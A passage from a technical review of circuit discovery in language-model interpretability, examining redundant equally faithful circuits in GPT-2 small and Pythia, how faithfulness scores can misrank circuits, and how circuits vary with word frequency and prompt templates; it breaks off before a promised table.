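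A shared bottleneck could resolve this conflict. Suppose the task needs a few essential edges, followed by many OR gates. Each sheaf would contain the essential edges and a different selection of alternatives from the OR gates. Removing any one sheaf would remove the essential edges, so the model would fail at the task even though unused alternatives remained. Chance-level accuracy after removal therefore doesn't show that a sheaf includes every gate. The edges that all 20 penalised IOI sheaves share may form such a bottleneck.

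The three-edge IOI sheaf does not fit neatly into any of the gates. In the full model, accuracy hardly changes when one of the three edges is missing, but collapses when any two are. An AND gate would fail with one edge missing, while an OR gate would keep working with two missing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may contain other kinds of gate, although they consider their three sufficient for the edges their searches find.

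### Are the alternative sheaves just backups?

Chen and colleagues argue that neither backup heads nor the hydra effect can account for their results because the alternative sheaves are active whenever the model runs normally. But zeroing everything outside a sheaf can't establish this. If a sheaf leaves out the usual name movers, they are zeroed, and any backup heads in the sheaf would then take over.

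Still, backups probably don't explain everything. The 20 penalised IOI sheaves cover 7,382 edges, many more than we would expect from a few substitute heads. A and B also share many components and differ mostly in how they connect them, whereas a backup mechanism replaces one component with another.

Chen and colleagues obtained different circuits by changing the order in which ACDC tests heads within a layer, which is further evidence against a pure backup account. A backup head must be in a later layer than the head it backs up, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. ACDC works backwards from the output, so it will usually test the backup while the original head is still in place, and remove the backup. Changing the order within a layer should therefore rarely affect which of the two ACDC keeps. OR gates between heads in the same layer could produce the different circuits, because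 both heads are active from the start.

So Chen and colleagues are probably right that backups don't cover everything they found, although some of their sheaves may still rely on them.

### More circuits than outputs

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, that a task has several faithful circuits with little overlap. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to each logit on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' effects, and different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum.

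The argument has three assumptions:

- Each edge adds its signal to the residual stream, and an excluded edge adds nothing. The model's rescaling of signals is ignored.
- The effects of edges on the logits also add up, with an error of at most η.
- On every prompt, the full model's top answer leads by at least γ, and the circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than γ/2. The top answer then can't change, because it loses less than γ/2 and any rival gains less than γ/2.

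The main theorem also assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with matching sums exist, and it implies that both circuits are then as accurate as the full model. A separate counting argument shows that such pairs exist. It uses the pigeonhole principle, by which some box must hold at least two objects if there are more objects than boxes.

For example, a graph with 20 edges has 184,756 circuits of 10 edges each. If no edge changes a logit by more than 1, a circuit's 10 edge effects on each logit sum to between −10 and 10, and rounding the sum to the nearest whole number leaves 21 possible values. For one prompt and two logits, there are 21 × 21 = 441 possible combinations. At least 419 circuits must therefore share the same combination, and any two of them agree to within 1 on both logits.

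In general, let s be the number of edges in a circuit, B the largest effect of any edge on a logit, and δ the width to which we round. If there are N prompts and m logits per prompt, the number of boxes is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^(N × m),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the graph has more than K circuits of size s, two of them must share a box.

The two circuits might still share almost all their edges. Guaranteeing low overlap requires some box to contain more circuits than can overlap heavily with any given one. Chen and colleagues derive a condition for this by dividing the total number of circuits by K and comparing the result with the maximum number that can overlap heavily with a given circuit.

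### Does the argument apply to GPT-2 small?

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of prompts. In the small example, a second prompt raises it from 441 to 194,481, which is more than the number of circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument also does not guarantee that any two circuits in GPT-2 small agree. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP block, so the model has 12 × 13 = 156 edges. The most common circuit size is 78 edges, and there are about 6 × 10^45 possible circuits of that size. The logits of just the two names on 100 IOI prompts give 200 numbers to match. The formula allows at least two values for each number, so K is at least 2^200, or about 10^60, which means there are far more boxes than circuits.

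Rounding each logit to one of two values is also unrealistically coarse. If we round to the size of the largest single-edge effect, the guarantee holds for at most ten prompts, regardless of circuit size. If the circuits had to match on the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it would not hold for even one prompt.

The argument gives a better guarantee in the finer graph that the searches use. With 32,491 edges and circuits of 1,000 edges, the same rounding guarantees a match on up to about 290 prompts, or about 13 if the overlap must also be 10% or less. But the assumption that effects add up is harder to defend in this graph, because most edges affect the output only through later components.

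The 156-edge version also misses the main difference between the sheaves. It can include or exclude a component's output but can't represent which later components receive it, so two circuits with the same components but different wiring would count as identical.

A second problem is that two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but both may disagree with the full model. Chen and colleagues get agreement with the full model from their third assumption, which already requires it. Taken literally, that assumption would make every circuit faithful, even an empty one. A particular circuit matches the full model only if the effects of the edges it removes are small or cancel out, and the counting argument doesn't show that this happens.

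The assumption of additive effects also conflicts with the evidence for redundancy. An OR gate isn't additive, because losing the second edge matters much more than losing the first. The three core IOI edges don't behave additively either. Removing any two reduces accuracy to about 31%, and removing the third as well makes almost no further difference. If their effects on the logits added up, the small effect of removing the third would suggest that each edge has almost no effect by itself, so removing two should do little damage. The assumption is even harder to justify for sheaves, because they remove about 97% of the edges at once and a linear approximation is most reliable for small changes.

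The theorem therefore doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has several faithful circuits for IOI, but matching circuits may still be common. The formula uses the widest range the sums could cover, whereas positive and negative effects tend to cancel, so real sums should cluster in a much smaller range. IOI prompts also come from a few templates, so 200 logits may vary in only a few independent ways. If ten numbers could describe them, even the 156-edge graph would have far more circuits than boxes.

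The counting argument is most useful for explaining when to expect many circuits. A larger graph has more candidate circuits, while more varied prompts and stricter metrics add conditions that each candidate has to meet. This fits the toy experiments, where wider networks and simpler tasks had more redundant circuits. It also fits the Edge Pruning results, where circuits from different runs overlapped much less when the loss covered only the answer than when it covered the whole vocabulary.

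## Does an equal faithfulness score mean that two circuits are equally good?

Some faithful circuits may look interchangeable only because the score misses the differences between them. For example, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used mean ablation to test two IOI circuits for GPT-2 small: the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand, and a 6,498-edge circuit from EAP-IG. The circuits recovered 96% and 99% of the full model's logit difference, respectively. Based on the published figures, we calculate that they give the same answer as the full model on about 98.8% and 98.6% of prompts.

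GPT-2 small gets 884 of the 100,000 test prompts wrong. The EAP-IG circuit repeats the model's mistake on 41.7% of these, and the hand-found circuit on only 15.2%. Overall agreement hardly reflects this gap, because the mistakes make up less than 1% of the prompts. Edge Pruning's circuits recover 149% of the logit difference but repeat only 11.4% of the mistakes. Because they do the task better than the model does, they are a poor account of how it fails.

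Mistakes tend to occur when the two names have similar logits, so a small disturbance can change the answer. But when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, a gap between them remained for every IOI circuit.

They also showed that the hand-found circuit lacks specific components. When they added 63 outputs of attention heads at particular token positions, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit repeated on fresh prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind never raised the share of repeated mistakes above 41.3%. Many of the recovered mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the added heads' input from a word such as "bone" with the input they would get from "snack", the circuit gave the right name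 on 107 of 137 prompts.

### Can the worse circuit get the higher score?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness can rank two circuits in the wrong order. They suspected a problem they call context distortion. During a faithfulness test, the circuit's components receive some replaced signals, so they may behave differently than they do in the intact model. A circuit could then outscore one that matches the model more closely, because it performs better with the replaced signals.

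For each pair of circuits, they measured two things on separate sets of 100 prompts:

- F is the faithfulness score, here the negative of the KL divergence from the intact model. They computed it under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
- Q is the share of held-out prompts on which the circuit gives the intact model's answer. They always computed it under resampling, using signals from three other prompts in turn. For greater-than, Q is the share of valid later years instead.

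A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F. Both circuits in a pair have the same size, because larger circuits tend to preserve more of the model's behaviour. A score that ordered circuits at random would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if there were many ties, since ties don't count as misranked.

Geng and colleagues first compared variants of published circuits for four tasks, which they made by replacing between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. They then compared circuits from four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP. Edge-SP learns a mask over the edges by gradient training. They ran each method 30 times per task, and each run returned a circuit of the same size as the published one.

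The table gives the share of pairs misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in Q from choosing the circuit with the higher F, in percentage points:

| Circuits compared | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Edited, greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
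| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, most of these errors cause little loss. The median loss among the edited circuits was 1 percentage point. For IOI, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 1 point equals three answers. Only 333 of the 50,535 edited pairs, or 0.7%, were misranked with a loss of 5 points or more.

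The rates are higher for the circuits that searches found, probably because those circuits are closer in quality. Swapping 75% of the IOI circuit's edges cut its average agreement with the model from 99.0% to 47.7%, so many edited pairs are easy to rank. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 98.1% for IOI and 99.7% for greater-than, so they differ little in agreement. Equally faithful circuits are similarly close, so a small difference in their scores is weak evidence of which is better.

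Zero ablation, by contrast, ranked the edited circuits no better than chance on the greater-than task, and the pairs it misranked differed by 25.5 points on average.

Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues found that, under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the discovered pairs, compared with 16.4% for the difference in logits and 17.6% for the difference in probabilities. Across the three ablations, all three metrics gave the wrong ranking in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, but the loss was at least 5 points in only 144 of these.

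### Worse by which standard?

Some of these reversals may not be mistakes at all. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" and "John" probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 on one prompt, and 0.90 and 0.10 on another:

- Circuit 1 gives 0.48 and 0.52 on the first prompt and matches the model exactly on the second. Its average KL divergence is 0.0016, but it gives the model's answer on only one of the two prompts.
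- Circuit 2 matches the model exactly on the first prompt and gives 0.60 and 0.40 on the second. Its average KL divergence is 0.113, about 70 times as large, but it gives the model's answer on both.

KL divergence misranks this pair by Geng and colleagues' definition, but circuit 1 is arguably the better copy of the model, since it is off by only 0.04 on a prompt where the model was nearly undecided. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree for this reason, so they report the size of the losses as well as their frequency.

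The held-out test also uses resampling, so context distortion can affect Q as well as F. When F uses zero ablation, a reversal shows that the two ablations order the circuits differently, but not which order is right. Someone who accepts only sheaves could treat the zero-ablation order as correct and the held-out order as wrong. When F also uses resampling, both measures put the circuits in the same kind of altered context, so the reversal must come from the different metrics or prompts. Distortion can still contribute if it changes probabilities more than answers.

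Q also measures only behaviour. For Python documentation, the published circuit gives the model's answer on 34.0% of held-out prompts and Edge-SP's circuits do so on an average of 37.2%, but the higher figure doesn't make Edge-SP's circuits closer to the model's mechanism.

InterpBench avoids part of this problem because it is a collection of small transformers whose builders specified the circuits, so the correct circuits are known. Geng and colleagues compared these circuits with edited versions on ten of its tasks. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 50 of 1,769 pairs, and none of these errors led to a loss of 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, it misranked 539, and 364 of these errors led to a loss of at least 5 points. Resampling therefore seldom led to a bad choice here, at least when the alternatives were random edits.

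### Restoring the context

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results. The circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least 0.5 points, and F misranked them on both sets of prompts, which excludes many accidental reversals. For each pair, they then restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 random selections of signals. They counted a repair only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on the held-out prompts.

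They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that they had misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the wrong order, because a search with 50 attempts may find a selection that reverses almost any close ranking, right or wrong. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how easy it is to reverse a ranking. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score because restored signals can carry information that the circuit would not compute by itself.

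### Earlier warnings about overlap and faithfulness

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues showed that overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for faithfulness. They looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. A single missing edge can lower faithfulness this much. On the subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits failed largely because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

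They found the same problem when they ran one task's circuit on another task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.20 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

Later work has supported the criticism of EAP. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP-IG found circuits with 5% of the edges and a median faithfulness of 0.90. With plain EAP, 17 of 59 scores were below 0.3, even on the data used for the search. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. In *GKnow* (2026), a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit found for that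 task.

Hanna and colleagues had themselves warned that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such concerns into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, and lower on the other half.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
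- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit passed the other two tests, the Python documentation circuit passed only the minimality test, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none.

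Makou and colleagues cite the study by Shi and colleagues as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. These circuits did well on looser tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. For all four tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

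The minimality results help explain why so many circuits are equally faithful. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, without losing faithfulness. If half of a circuit's edges are unnecessary, replacing them all with other unnecessary edges could produce an equally faithful circuit that has an overlap of only 33% with the original.

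### How one prompt can decide the average

Two circuits can also tie or swap ranks because of how researchers average the score. The ratio form of faithfulness divides by the change in the full model's task score from the corrupted to the clean version of a prompt, so it becomes extreme when that change is close to zero.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern across prompts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts with a weak response. The ratios still varied greatly when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation is not simply due to one average circuit fitting some prompts badly.

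Division by a small number is only part of the explanation, since the gap could have shrunk in proportion to the response. Wu and colleagues found that it doesn't, because a stronger response comes mostly from the highest-scoring edges, while the many low-scoring edges contribute about the same amount whether the response is strong or weak. The excluded edges therefore account for a larger share of the total on a prompt with a weak response.

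For a single prompt, the division can't change which of two circuits is closer to the model, because both have the same denominator. It can change the order once we average over prompts. Suppose the model's response is 0.5 on 99 prompts and 0.005 on one:

| | Gap on the 99 prompts | Gap on the last prompt | Average of the ratios | Total gap / total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 12.0% | 2.1% |
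| Circuit 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 9.9% | 10.0% |

Circuit 1 is closer to the model on 99 of the 100 prompts but looks worse when we average the ratios. We can avoid this by dividing the total gap by the total response, or by reporting the gap without dividing.

### Which ties would remain?

Several of these tests could separate circuits that tie on accuracy. Comparing whole output distributions is the easiest, and comparing mistakes is also easy if the model makes enough of them. The full model makes no mistakes on the prompts that Chen and colleagues used for IOI, so comparing mistakes would require a larger or harder set. Repeating the accuracy test under another ablation would show whether the tie depends on the replaced signals.

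Equally faithful circuits can also differ in how much damage removing them from the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage to the circuit's task as a share of the damage from patching all candidate components, then subtracts the average damage to other tasks. If removing a circuit causes 90% of the possible damage to IOI and an average of 60% to other tasks, the circuit scores 0.3. An equally faithful circuit that causes 80% and 10% scores 0.7.

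Removal tests can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI circuit under resampling did more damage than removing the whole model. Backup heads can also hide the importance of the heads they replace. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group of IOI heads, the main name movers had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When the researchers stopped later components from compensating, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

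Sheaves A and B for IOI tie on accuracy and on how much removing them damages IOI performance, so some of these tests would not distinguish them. Their output distributions or their effects on other tasks might still differ.

Other ties cannot be broken by any test that looks only at outputs. In the XOR network, the circuit with neurons A and B produces exactly the same output as the circuit with neurons C and D for all four inputs, and each still solves the task if we remove the other. We can tell them apart only by looking at the activity of their neurons.

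## Do different circuits carry out different computations?

Two circuits that share few edges may still compute the answer in the same way. If two heads copy the same name to the output, one circuit can include the first head and another can include the second, but both use the same method. Two circuits can also use different methods, as the two in the XOR network do. Neither edge overlap nor a faithfulness score on one set of prompts can distinguish these cases.

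Makou and colleagues compared circuits for the same task with common and rare words, and concluded that the circuits look different but compute the same thing. Studies that change the sentence pattern as well as the words have found signs of differences in the computation itself.

### Copying common and rare words

In Makou and colleagues' copying task, the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth word. In the corrupted version, random words replace the second copy of the five, so nothing indicates what comes next.

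The rule is the same whatever the words are. The researchers counted how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training text and formed four frequency bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths. In four conditions, each prompt used words from only one band. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in proportion to the words' frequency.

They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with fresh prompts for each run, which gave 75 circuits. They used one threshold per model for all conditions. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of prompts right in every band. The smallest got 30% right in the lowest band and 67% in the highest, so its results are harder to interpret.

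Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the 1.4B model, the average overlap was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band found with different prompts. The gap was statistically reliable but small, between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models. A researcher who ran one search on common words and one on rare words might infer two mechanisms from an overlap of 0.37, although nearly all of the disagreement comes from repeating the search with different prompts.

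### Running each circuit on the other bands

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the circuits also behave differently. They called the edges found in all five conditions the universal core, and those found in only one condition band-specific. For each band, they measured how much accuracy the core gained when they added the band's own edges, first on that band's prompts and then on the other four conditions:

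transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

An efficiency of 100% means the added edges help every condition equally, and one near zero means they help only their own band.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) | Transfer efficiency | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the core alone |
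|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% | 14% |

The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points.

The gains look too large to come from band-specific edges alone. In every model, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the core and the band's full circuit, yet Makou and colleagues report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that they added all of a band's edges outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. In that case, the efficiency shows that a whole circuit found with one band works almost as well on the others, with a loss of 1.6 to 2.9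 percentage points, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the edges that only one band has.

Other results suggest that the band-specific edges are mostly noise. Only 1% to 2% of them recur in all three draws, and 87% to 93% appear in just one. Alone, they give 0% accuracy, although a few scattered edges would rarely form a working path. When the researchers ranked all edges with EAP-IG, 59% to 84% of the band-specific edges fell outside the top k, where k is the size of the circuit, while core edges ranked well within the top k. The band-specific edges therefore seem to have scores that nearly tie at the cut-off.

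The universal core performs poorly in the larger models, keeping only 14% of the circuit's accuracy at 1.4B. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70M. Alternative routes could explain this difference. Suppose copying needs a signal that can travel along either of two edges, and four of the five circuits keep the first edge while one keeps the second. The universal core would fail because it contains neither edge, but the edges shared by most conditions would still work because they include the first. A small set of edges common to all circuits is therefore weak evidence that the circuits have little in common.

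The shared parts include the heads that researchers already associate with copying. Previous-token heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use this record to find what followed the current word when it last appeared. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism lies in the universal core. Band-specific edges more often involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

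Makou and colleagues also checked whether the circuits get the same prompts right. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, and pairs from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, so the mistakes don't seem to depend on the band. This agreement is about what chance would produce. The circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, and two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on 79% of prompts at 88% accuracy and 92% at 96% accuracy. Like Mahale's IOI circuits, these circuits may mostly fail on different prompts.

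### Rare words may need something extra

Transfer efficiency depended on the direction of transfer, which the average doesn't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two lower bands got 92.1% of prompts right on the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands got only 71.7% right on the lower ones. The other models showed the same asymmetry, with gaps of 4.7 to 13.8 points.

The average can hide this. Suppose the low-frequency edges add 70 points on rare words and 80 on common ones, while the high-frequency edges add 80 points on common words and 62 on rare ones. The average gain is then 75 points on a circuit's own band and 71 on the other, an efficiency of 95%, even though the high-frequency circuit lacks something needed for rare words.

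Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry in transfer to circuit size. In the 1.4B model, low-frequency circuits keep 3.2% of the edges, while circuits for the highest-frequency band keep 2.5%. In most models, the larger circuits contain much of the smaller ones. This explains why transfer works better in one direction, but not why ACDC keeps more edges for rare words. The extra edges may strengthen the same copying signal, or they may carry out an additional step. Comparing low- and high-frequency circuits of equal size would show whether the particular edges matter or only their number.

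The full model also treats rare words differently, in that its predictions settle in later layers than they do for common words. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. Predictions settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for low-frequency words and 61% to 72% of the way for high-frequency words. The researchers interpret this as a difference in timing within one mechanism, but its cause is unknown.

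Circuits also had a small advantage on their own band, which was statistically significant in all five models under resampling. Makou and colleagues regard it as a by-product of the ablation, because it was no longer significant under zero or mean ablation. The evidence for this is weak. Circuits in the three largest models hardly work under zero ablation, so there is little performance to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, two to four times as large as under resampling, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. The clearest support for their view comes from the 160M model, where the gain under zero ablation was 12.7 points on both a circuit's own band and the others.

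### Swapping internal states

Circuits can transfer between conditions even if the model represents the information differently in each. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the model on two prompts with different answers. At one layer, they replaced the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt with that from the second, and recorded whether the model then gave the second prompt's answer.

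At the most effective layer, the swap carried the answer over at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. The rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands. Swaps in the first three layers never carried the answer over. Measured with a related method, the information distinguishing the bands takes up only 12 to 32 dimensions of the residual stream, at most 6.3% of its width.

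This test is weak because the most effective layer comes late. It is the last layer in three of the five models, and the other two have only two layers after it. By then, the residual stream at the last position already contains the answer, so two different methods of finding the sixth word would both pass if they wrote it there in the same form. Swapping an intermediate result would reveal more. For example, we could swap the outputs of previous-token heads between prompts with common words and prompts with rare words, then check whether the induction heads can still use them.

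### Would these tests detect a real difference?

Finding no difference is informative only if the method can detect differences that exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. With one cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy what followed it. With the other cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table it had memorised.

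Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. So before the researchers searched for any circuits, they knew that the two rules used different components.

For these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between draws. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. The average transfer efficiency between rules was −6%, so the edges specific to one rule slightly harmed the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference, in which one rule relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The control doesn't show whether the method could distinguish two computations that use the same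 heads.

One limit stated in the study is that ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so two bands that use an edge at different positions would appear to use it in the same way. The circuits also can't show which features a component uses. The smallest own-band advantage the tests could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The findings come from one family of models and one kind of variation, with only three draws per condition. They depend mainly on ACDC, although EAP-IG circuits had an own-band advantage of at most 4.6 points, and their overlap with ACDC's circuits was 0.28 to 0.60.

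Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. Each prompt required "is" or "are" after a subject and a second noun of the opposite number, and only noun frequency changed. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three bands with matched word lengths, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only the 410M model had a statistically significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer worked better from high to low frequency. The extra edges for rare words may therefore be specific to copying.

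### How source-level evaluation hides the differences

These comparisons depend on testing only the edges the search selected. Many studies instead restore every edge leaving a component if the search selected any of them. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 409 outgoing edges, so selecting one restores all 409.

Source-level evaluation can make a poor circuit look excellent. In the 1.4B model, the universal core gets about 12% of prompts right by itself, and source-level evaluation raises this by 85 points. In the 70M model, the increase is 22 points. Source-level evaluation can also make different circuits indistinguishable. If two circuits select different edges from the same components, the test restores the same full set of edges for both, so their scores must be identical. Comparing wiring therefore requires edge-level tests.

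### Changing the sentence pattern

Changing a prompt's template can alter the circuit much more than changing its words. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts with different templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

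They also exchanged the circuits of two prompts. The first was "The senators like to watch television shows and", with "The senator likes" at the start of its corrupted version. The second was "The teachers the parent", with "parents" as the corrupted last word. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.126. The scores below give the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

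| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| Teachers | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The teachers circuit works fairly well on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit fails on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the senators circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. Supporting this conclusion would require a comparison with an empty circuit, which gives the same output as the corrupted prompt and so would probably favor the wrong verb forms too. If the empty circuit also scored about −0.22, the senators circuit would have no effect on the teachers prompt, rather than a harmful one.

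The position of the changed word may explain much of the difference. In the senators prompt, the changed word is near the start, so attention heads have to carry information about it to the end. In the teachers prompt, it is the last word, and everything before it is identical in the clean and corrupted versions, so a circuit doesn't have to carry that information between positions. If so, the circuits differ because the prompts require different computations, even though both prompts follow the same grammatical rule.

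Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. The agreement results are more hopeful, since 30 kinds of prompt fell into just two groups. A modest number of circuits might cover most templates, but this would need to be tested on templates outside the original set.

They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates, but sparsity did not merge the circuits. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss.

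### The same head with different signals

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found groups of circuits within IOI. Its method, ACC++, traces one circuit per prompt from a single run of the model and needs no corrupted prompts. It starts from components that directly affect the answer and traces what makes each attention head attend where it does. It splits the head's attention calculation into separate directions, each of which serves as a channel from earlier components. It then removes the most influential component-channel pairs until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. These pairs become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process further back in the model.

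One study applied ACC++ to 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings, each in both name orders, and grouped the resulting circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order. In Pythia-160M, they split mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B, they did not split consistently by either. The groups were clearest when two circuits counted as sharing an edge only if the edge used the same channel in both.

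The difference in GPT-2 small mainly involves head 9.9, one of the name movers. It appears in the typical circuit for both orders, but the signals it receives at the end of the prompt point in partly opposite directions. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to this mark. When the answer is the first name, the mark would pick out "John", the wrong answer, and the head relies on more general cues from the sentence structure.

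A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But the signals differ regardless of how they are described. The difference also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that sheaves for a single name order can work without the three-edge core.

An edge-level transfer test can miss this kind of difference because it preserves an edge along with whatever signal it carries. If both name orders used the same edges but sent different signals along them, each circuit would work perfectly on the other order, even if the shared components carried out different computations. Franco and colleagues did not run the circuits for one name order on the other, so how far those circuits can replace each other is unknown.

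### How averaging mixes circuits

Most searches average each edge's score over all prompts before they choose the edges. Suppose that half of the prompts use template 1 and half use template 2:

| Edge | Score on template 1 | Score on template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| d | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

A circuit limited to two edges contains a and b, a combination that the model doesn't use on either template. If 65% of the prompts use template 1, edge b's average falls to 0.35 and edge c replaces it in the circuit. Edge d matters as much as any other edge on both templates, but the search drops it because its positive and negative effects cancel in the even mixture. So the circuit depends on the proportions of the templates as well as on the model.

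A high faithfulness score doesn't reveal the mixture. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrated this by deliberately combining two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. These are the faithfulness scores of circuits with 5% of the edges:

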